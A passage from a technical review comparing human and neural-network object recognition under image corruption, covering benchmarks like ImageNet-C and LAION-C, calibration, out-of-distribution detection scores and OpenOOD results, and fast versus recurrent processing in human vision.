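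Training on more distortions did not solve this. One network was trained on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions in its training set but reached only about 11% to 14% accuracy on the one left out, where chance was 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. A network can apparently learn to handle one kind of noise in a way that doesn't work for another. For instance, ignoring isolated black and white pixels would help with salt-and-pepper noise but not when every pixel is slightly wrong. Nobody can list every distortion a camera might produce, so a second check might help with those missing from training.

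### Texture, outlines and small parts

People and networks may differ under noise because they rely on different evidence. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

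Noise would harm a classifier more if it relied on texture. The pattern of fur is only a few pixels across, so noise in individual pixels can hide it. A cat's outline runs across hundreds of pixels, so a filter that averages over a small area can remove much of the noise without losing the outline.

To test whether shape helps, the same researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust than the standard network to almost every distortion they tried, although it had trained on none of them. Blur hurt it more, perhaps because the repainting had added so much fine detail. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it was 60.2% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both kinds of picture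 and then fine-tuned on photographs reached 76.7%.

It is less clear that the preference for shape caused the improvement. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, also tested networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Networks trained more strongly in this way preferred shape more but coped worse with random distortions. Training on repainted pictures may therefore help for some other reason, such as exposing the network to more variety.

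*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that CNNs rely mainly on texture. In the cat-and-elephant pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, which made it a stronger cue. People had also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how accurate 20 people and several networks remained.

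Burgert and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall outline but leaves fairly large parts intact. With 36 smaller squares it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that the network mostly depends on local shape, meaning the edges and contours of small parts. But their smoothing test may understate the role of texture, because by their own measure a very similar filter left about half of the texture in place.

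Under both accounts, noise should lower accuracy because it damages fine details, including surface patterns and the edges of small parts. The weakness isn't inherent to CNNs. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern method kept 62% of its accuracy with the 36 shuffled squares, more than twice as much as the standard version.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Comparing networks requires a fixed set of distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created one called ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

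| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Gaussian noise makes an image look like a photograph taken in low light, and shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles. Researchers may train networks on ordinary ImageNet and other images, but the rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions.

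Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by AlexNet's. If E_s,c is the share of images a network mislabels at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. An mCE of 77 means that a network makes about 77% as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted images, not that it mislabels 77% of them.

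A network can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 40% of clean images and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of images at the five severities of some corruption. A newer network mislabels 25% of clean images and 30%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% of corrupted ones. The newer network's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%. But corruption adds a total of 155 percentage points to its error rates and 150 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 155/150, or about 103%.

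ResNet-50's real results followed this pattern, with an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It was more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it was more accurate on clean ones, and corruption lowered its accuracy slightly more than it lowered AlexNet's.

Larger networks did improve on both measures. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 had 62.2 and 80.1, although its error on clean images was only 1.9 percentage points lower. Adding repainted photographs to ResNet-50's training set lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, about as much as switching to ResNeXt-50 did.

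### What more data and augmentation changed

By 2021 the best networks were at least as accurate as people on most distortions. That year, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people gave 85,120 answers under the same 200-millisecond limit as before. The best networks beat people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and rotation. People still did better on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

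The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The strongest networks in this comparison trained on 14 million to 940 million images, far more than ImageNet provides. One of them, Noisy Student, trained on 300 million and beat people by a large margin overall. Some of these networks had a conventional design, so strong results did not require a new architecture, though transformers did better than CNNs when both trained on ImageNet alone.

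Augmentation, or randomly altering training pictures while keeping their labels, also helped in some cases. Three networks trained with SimCLR did unusually well on uniform noise and low contrast, although their augmentations were only cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur. SimCLR learns without labels, but ordinary labelled training with the same augmentations worked just as well. A varied set of alterations can therefore protect against some noise that was not in the training set, although adding other distortions did not do so in the 2018 experiments.

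Neither result proves that networks can now handle distortions that are new to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge web image collections already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training included similar pictures. The paper also cites earlier evidence that some augmentations worked on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

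### How current networks compare with people

To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web, each at five levels of intensity. They tested 58 vision networks, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose AI models that accept images. For comparison, 19 people looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose among 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five levels. It includes EVA02-L, a large transformer, as an example of the strongest networks.

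| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
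| Covered with small stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

EVA02-L beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. This time people had long enough to look at the picture more than once, so the strongest networks matched people even without a strict time limit. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, was far behind. GPT-4o was about level with the best person overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

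People still beat every network in one extreme case, the highest intensity of vertical lines. The pictures still contained enough information for a network to use, since a large transformer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on these exact distortions improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. As in 2018, training on a particular distortion greatly improved accuracy on it.

The networks' large lead on covered objects may come from the background. The stickers hid about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks guessed the object from the scenery still visible. If a classifier has already used the sea behind an object to label it a boat, a second check of that label against the sea adds little independent evidence.

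People still tend to recognise objects under strong blur better than many widely used networks do. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 2021 experiments, grouping distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. The networks were usually more accurate than people on clean or lightly distorted pictures, but people were often more accurate when the blur was strong enough to make recognition hard for them. In 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and severity, people did not clearly beat chance, so those combinations cannot show whether people or networks recognise objects better.

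Xu and colleagues also found that the networks and people tended to fail on different pictures, even when their accuracy was similar. Vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together, made the most human-like errors, but two people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people. A human reviewer can therefore help a network, because the reviewer will recognise some of the pictures that it gets wrong.

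VLMs handle mild corruption well but lose accuracy under severe noise. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common kinds of noise, blur and snow, and attributes this to such pictures in their training data. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a VLM that matches pictures to captions, on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise clearly lowered its accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise did so from severity 4. The losses were largest at severity 5, where the corruption often hides the object completely.

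*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related, so a more accurate VLM is not necessarily more robust. It also describes a test of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. In a third example, a study by Bao and colleagues, CLIP's embeddings bunched together as corruption became more severe, both within each category and between categories, which makes it harder to tell a dog from a cat.

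The best networks now match or beat people at recognising objects despite noise, low contrast or partial covering, at most severities where people can still recognise anything. The measured exceptions are strong blur and a few extreme distortions. Older networks trained only on ImageNet still do much worse.

### Confidence on corrupted pictures

Lower accuracy would do less harm if confidence fell with it, because software could then set the doubtful pictures aside. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods of estimating confidence on data that differed from the training set. Corrections applied after training, such as temperature scaling, gave inadequate estimates on this data. Methods that average the predictions of several models did better.

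Temperature scaling works less well on noisy pictures because developers choose its single constant using clean ones. Suppose that, after scaling, a classifier's average confidence and accuracy on clean pictures are both 80%. If noise cuts its accuracy to 40% but its average confidence only to 65%, a larger constant could remove the overconfidence on noisy pictures but would make the classifier underconfident on clean ones.

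The correction can even do harm if a network starts out underconfident. It has to raise the network's confidence on clean pictures, and the same constant also raises it on heavily corrupted pictures, where the network makes many more mistakes. This probably explains the harm that Hekler and colleagues saw with EVA.

Good calibration would not recover the lost accuracy. If noise cuts a classifier's accuracy to 40% and its average confidence falls to match, a rule that accepts only labels with at least 80% confidence must reject at least half of the noisy pictures, including some that the classifier labelled correctly.

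## Detecting unusual inputs from the classifier's own scores and features

A second check takes time, so it has to do better than the fastest alternative, a familiarity score computed from the logits or features that the classifier has already produced. Most of these scores work on a trained network without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues timed many of them on batches of 200 photographs. Some, including plain confidence, added almost nothing to the running time, while others increased it by orders of magnitude.

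### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's original detector used confidence itself, which papers on the subject call the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S(x) = max_k p_k

The reasoning is that an unfamiliar image should fit none of the categories well, so the network should spread the probability among them.

The energy score, whose name comes from statistical physics, keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards:

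S(x) = log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

In the dog, cat and horse classifier, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of −5, −8 and −9, but the energy scores are 5.07 and −4.93. If a picture has few of the features that the network associates with any category, all of its logits should be low, which makes the energy score low even when confidence is high. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the confidence, so for confident labels it is close to the largest logit.

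Standard training doesn't directly make the logits high for familiar images, because the training loss depends only on the differences between logits. Experiments are needed to determine whether energy detects unusual inputs better than confidence does.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. It uses the average feature vector μ_c of each category c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest average:

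d²(x) = min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, this is the sum of ((φ_i − μ_ci)/σ_i)² over all features, where σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i. A feature that is 3 away from its average μ_ci adds 36 to the sum if σ_i is 0.5, but only 1 if σ_i is 3. The method assumes that the training images of each category form a single cloud in feature space, and that all the clouds have the same shape.

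Nearest-neighbour distance makes no such assumption. As Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, describe it, the method scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its K-th nearest training image:

S(x) = −‖φ̂(x) − φ̂_(K)‖

Using the K-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from making nearby inputs look familiar. The nearest-neighbour method can need much more storage than the Mahalanobis distance, however. Storing the 768 ViT-B/16 features of every ImageNet training image takes about a billion numbers, whereas the averages and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance take about 1.4 million.

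A third group of methods edits the features before computing a score such as energy. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) describes the main ones. ReAct caps large feature values, because unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally high values that inflate the logits. ASH sets the smaller features to zero, and one version of it, ASH-S, also scales up the rest. SCALE keeps all features but multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest ones.

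### How two scores can disagree

Suppose a classifier for dogs and cats has only two features, which are independent and normally distributed. The first averages 2 for dogs and −2 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0 for both animals, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The logits are 2φ_1 for dog and −2φ_1 for cat, so the second feature has no effect on the label.

Now the classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane, with features 2 and 3. The logits are 4 and −4, which gives a confidence of 0.9997 that the image shows a dog. A dog with average features gets the same confidence and energy score. But the aeroplane's squared Mahalanobis distance is (0/1)² + (3/0.5)² = 36, far more than for almost any real dog.

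A photograph of a dog and a cat together could have the opposite problem:

| Image | Features | Confidence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 2 and 3 | 0.9997 | 36 |
| Dog and cat together | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images | – | about 0.85 | about 5.6 |

The confidence score wrongly accepts the aeroplane and wrongly rejects the picture of two familiar animals. The Mahalanobis distance correctly accepts the picture and rejects the aeroplane, but it rejects the aeroplane only because the aeroplane happened to be unusual in a feature that the network computes. If the aeroplane's features had been 2 and 0, both scores would have accepted it as a typical dog.

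### Training a network to be unsure

Instead of scoring a finished network, developers can train it to give low confidence to unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure does this with a second set of photographs, the outliers, which show things outside the classifier's categories. The training penalty becomes

L = average of −log p_y(x) over training images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers

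where y is the correct category of a training image x, x′ is an outlier, and α sets how much the outliers count. The second term is smallest when the network divides the probability evenly. With ten categories, it is 2.30 for an even split, and 4.15 if one category gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each.

The outliers can also serve as examples of an added "none" category. Rashid and colleagues found that this greatly improved detection for a CIFAR-10 network, with an FPR@95 of 5.7%, compared with 11.7% for outlier exposure. The difference was larger for CIFAR-100, where a standard network accepted 77.2% of the unfamiliar images, one trained with outlier exposure accepted 60.2%, and one with a "none" category accepted 27.5%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, however, calibration deteriorated more with a "none" category than with outlier exposure, possibly because corrupted pictures of known objects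 can resemble the outliers.

A "none" category also depends on having the right examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none". It recognised bottles and cans as "none", since they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Hein and colleagues trained on noise so that they didn't have to choose a set of outlier images. They scrambled the pixels of training images or drew pixel values at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. Noise made up half of every training batch, and the penalty for a noise image was the logarithm of the network's confidence in it. A stronger version of the method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first searches near each noise image for the image that gives the highest confidence. The search takes 40 steps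 and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the network's confidence in the altered image.

The table shows mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%:

| Test images | Standard training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
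| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

ACET solved the problem it was designed for without making the network less accurate on CIFAR-10. It also cut FPR@95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%. But FPR@95 on photographs of other objects barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%. A network can evidently learn that noise is unfamiliar without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. ACET also lowered the network's confidence on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs from 100% to 63.3%, but confidence still separated them from unaltered photographs no better than chance (AUROC 0.512).

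ACET moves a ReLU network's overconfidence further from the training data but does not remove it. In the experiment that scaled up random noise, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. When the images were brought back into the valid pixel range, the share with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. With house numbers as the training set, half of the images still had confidence above 95%.

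Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 ImageNet categories. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar images, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But accuracy on corrupted pictures and on pictures of the same classes from other datasets fell by more than 10%. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of images may also lower its confidence on unusual pictures of the classes it was trained to recognize.

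### What OpenOOD measured

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues test about 40 methods under the same conditions. The four sets of familiar images are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and a 200-category subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, there are two near-OOD sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. The three far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). Many detectors have constants to tune, and earlier papers sometimes tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD provides separate validation images for tuning.

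The table gives the average AUROC for some of the methods. The classifier is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
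| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Energy does better than confidence on ImageNet's far-OOD images, so the size of the logits carries some information about how familiar an image is. On the near-OOD images, using energy instead of confidence makes no difference.

Near-OOD images remain harder to detect. Years of work raised the far-OOD score on ImageNet from 0.852 to 0.957, but the near-OOD score only from 0.760 to 0.782. At 0.782, the detector ranks a random near-OOD image as more familiar than a random ImageNet photograph 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have designed their methods mostly for far-OOD sets. Scores also differ widely between near-OOD sets. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports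 an AUROC for ReAct of about 0.73 on SSB-hard and 0.82 on NINCO, compared with 0.95 on iNaturalist.

Special training helped mainly on small datasets. LogitNorm, which fixes the overall size of the logits during training, scored 0.923 on near-OOD and 0.967 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, better than any score in the table. On ImageNet it scored 0.746 and 0.915, well behind ASH. Ordinary augmentation helped more on ImageNet. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's near-OOD score from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest in the benchmark.

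Outlier exposure gave the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, 0.883 compared with 0.803 for plain confidence. But the outliers were similar to one of the near-OOD test sets, and the far-OOD result of 0.814 was lower than for nearest-neighbour distance, which used no outliers. On the 200-category version of ImageNet, outlier exposure slightly improved near-OOD detection and slightly worsened far-OOD detection. *AOE* (2026) tests one refinement, which relabels the outliers, and uses the other 800 ImageNet categories as outliers for the 200-category classifier.

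### Known objects that look unusual

In the tests so far, every familiar image came from the same source as the training images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version, which they call full-spectrum detection. Its familiar images also include 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, pictures of ImageNet objects in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A detector should accept all of these because they show known categories.

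Most detectors did much worse, with near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet usually falling by more than 0.10. When the classifier's confidence was used as the score, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which trains the network with groups of related categories, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best result was 0.697, for a network trained with AugMix and scored with SHE, which compares an image with a stored pattern for each category. Detectors therefore often wrongly reject a blurred dog as if it were an unknown object.

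Some of those rejections would be useful, however. The network correctly labelled only 54% of the mixed set of familiar images, compared with 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If it labels a blurred dog as a cat, the benchmark still counts rejecting the picture as a mistake, although a user would be better off without the label. The drop in AUROC therefore overstates how many usable answers a detector rejects.

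### Newer detectors

Some of the best scores on ResNet-50 fail on more recent networks. Guglielmo and Masana compared several on ImageNet and added their own, called RAS. It sorts an image's features by size and replaces each value with the average value at that rank in familiar images. The order of the features stays the same, but their sizes now follow a typical profile. The table shows AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD sets together:

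| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.594 | 0.724 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.809 | 0.791 |
| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.269 | 0.227 |
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.652 | 0.686 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

ASH-S is worse than guessing on the two newer networks, so it usually ranks unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. Both ASH-S and SCALE divide the sum of all features by the sum of the largest ones. ResNet-50's features come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so this ratio is always at least 1. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 also produce negative features, so the sum of all features can be close to zero or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless. RAS has no constants to tune and is the most reliable of these scores across networks, although it is not the best on ResNet-50.

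The method of Yang and colleagues adapts during use by keeping a list of the least familiar images it has processed and lowering the score of any new image that resembles them. On the 200-category version of ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 0.857 for near-OOD images and 0.955 for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.824 for ordinary nearest-neighbour distance to 0.936, but near-OOD AUROC only from 0.802 to 0.821. The far-OOD test sets contain thousands of similar pictures, such as handwritten digits, so the list soon fills with useful examples. The method would probably help less with a camera that records one strange object at a time.

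The Mahalanobis distance has improved as well. A version called Mahalanobis++ first scales the feature vector to length 1. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, also take into account how much an image's distances to the category averages vary. A familiar image should be close to a few categories and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one may be about equally far from all of them. Their score, VarRatio, is

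S(x) = log(min_c d_c) − log(variance of d_c over the categories)

where d_c is the squared distance to category c and a higher score means a less familiar image. It did better than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks and averaged 0.891 across 11 ImageNet networks. That average is not directly comparable with the figures for ResNet-50, because the networks differ.

Detectors built on CLIP do only slightly better on the harder images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 0.842 on NINCO for one of them; ReAct scores 0.82.

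### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix these detectors, because they measure the wrong thing. An OOD detector is supposed to establish whether an image came from a different distribution than the training images. Confidence and energy instead reflect how clearly the network favours one of its labels, and feature distance reflects whether the image's features are unusual.

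Uncertainty can be high for a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so more than one label is correct and the network divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000. Scores based on the logits distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

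Uncertainty can also be low for an unfamiliar image. In one small experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with confidence indistinguishable from its confidence in real trucks. In larger networks, the logit-based scores did little better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

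A common response is to average several networks or estimate the uncertainty in a network's weights, because plausible networks should disagree most where training data are scarce. But this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same. Li and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that accounted for uncertainty in its weights. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a classifier with fixed weights.

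Adding a confidence score to a feature distance does not reliably improve detection. The sum was better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### How much the features can show

The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case of missing information. It detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. For larger networks, Li and colleagues used the linear detector that trains on some of the unfamiliar images before detecting the rest, which they call an oracle.

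The oracle's remaining errors are an estimate of what cannot be detected from the features. The strongest model tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on images from across the internet. Even its oracle had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD. A non-linear classifier might find a pattern that the linear oracle misses, so this is not a strict limit.

Real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle. Much of the gap came from irrelevant features, which add to an image's distance without helping to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the unfamiliar images to keep only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

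Lee and Kang's experiments suggest that an oracle's results overstate what a detector could learn. They trained a linear detector on familiar and unfamiliar images twice, first with unfamiliar images from the same dataset as the test images, then with unfamiliar images only from other datasets. The table compares the AUROC of both versions with that of VarRatio, which uses no unfamiliar images.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
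|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on the same OOD dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear, trained on other OOD datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| VarRatio | 0.891 | 0.808 |

Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the training did more harm than good. The effect was several times larger when a detector had information about which categories an image was close to. For example, a detector trained on fur seals could learn to flag anything close to "sea lion", but that would not help it detect doughnuts. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images did not inflate the results, so this problem does not undermine the benchmark's figures for simple scores.

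### The case for using them anyway

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector does not need to establish where an image came from. Zhang and colleagues define OOD images by their labels, so a photograph of a dog from a new camera does not count as OOD, although it comes from a different distribution. A user needs to know whether the label is usable. Uncertainty and feature distance both provide evidence about that, though neither measures it exactly. An AUROC of 0.957 on far-OOD images is useful for a score that needs no retraining.

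The definition also makes some of the failures less serious. If a network has low confidence because an image shows several objects or is badly corrupted, rejecting the image may prevent a wrong label. The benchmark counts the rejection as an error only because it tests whether the category is known, not whether the network labeled the image correctly.

The three-category network is also unusually limited. A network that separates 1,000 categories has to learn many more features, some of which will help with objects it has never seen. Li and colleagues agree that training on many varied images generally improves detection. On iNaturalist, a confidence threshold had an FPR@95 of 70.3% with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14. But some gains of this kind are more simply explained by overlap in the training data. Several of the networks that did best on ImageNet-OOD had already trained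 on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection its pictures come from, so the "unfamiliar" categories were not new to them.

None of this helps when an unfamiliar object has nearly the same features as a familiar one. Earlier layers might still contain a difference that the last layer has lost. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested this by averaging confidence scores from several layers. The averaging clearly improved detection with CLIP, but changed very little for transformers trained in the ordinary way on labelled images. But they passed each layer's features through the network's final classification step, which may have discarded some of the information they were looking for.

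## Fast recognition and slower checking in human vision

A detector that uses only a classifier's own features cannot recover information those features have lost. People can look again, and several proposals for a second check are modelled on human vision. People recognise many objects within a fraction of a second, and the brain keeps processing the image afterwards. It is much less clear whether this later processing tests the first guess.

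### The first 150 milliseconds

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds (ms) each and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. People were right 94% of the time, although they had never seen the photographs. Their median reaction time was 445 ms, but that includes the time needed to make the response, so the researchers also recorded electrical signals from the scalp. About 150 ms after a photograph appeared, signals at the front of the head began to differ depending on whether the photograph contained an animal, so the brain must have told the two kinds apart by then.

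Object recognition depends on a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, which ends in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. There, the combined activity of many neurons indicates which object is present. Because 150 ms is so short, many researchers concluded that fast recognition is mostly feedforward, meaning signals pass up the chain once, much as they pass through the layers of AlexNet.

The timing does not rule out feedback, which can affect the area immediately below within 10 ms, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. Deciding whether a photograph contains an animal is also easier than choosing among 1,000 categories.

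### Feedback and a coarse first guess

Signals also travel back down the ventral stream. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* cites anatomical studies that found feedback connections to be about as dense as feedforward ones. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) distinguish a fast feedforward sweep from the recurrent processing that follows it, in which feedback from higher areas and signals between neurons in the same area change what a neuron responds to. They argue that the sweep quickly picks out familiar combinations of features but probably cannot produce conscious sight. In many cases, recurrent processing must group an object's features before a person becomes aware of the object.

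*Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* describes a more specific role for feedback, proposed by the neuroscientist Moshe Bar. In his account, a blurry version of the image quickly reaches the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where it activates a few candidate identities. A domed top on a thin stem, for example, could be a mushroom, a lamp or an umbrella. The orbitofrontal cortex sends these candidates back to the IT cortex, which then has fewer possibilities to distinguish as the details arrive.

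Bar and colleagues tested this with brain imaging. According to *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception*, images with coarse information activated the orbitofrontal cortex 50 ms before the recognition areas in the temporal lobe. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex was linked with activity in early visual areas at about 85 ms and with activity in the ventral stream at about 135 ms. Images with only fine detail did not produce these links. This order fits the proposal, but it does not show that the signals carried candidate identities or that recognition depended on them.

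*Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images* describes Bar's candidates as possible matches for the ventral stream to validate. This validation resembles a classifier's second-stage check, but in Bar's account the coarse guess comes before the detailed analysis and guides it, whereas a classifier finishes its analysis before the check begins.

### Interrupting recognition with a mask

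Researchers often study recurrent processing with backward masking, in which they show an image briefly and then replace it with a meaningless pattern, the mask. The image's first sweep of activity has already moved up the ventral stream, but any feedback that returns to the early areas meets activity caused by the mask. If some images need feedback more than others, the mask should make those images harder to recognise.

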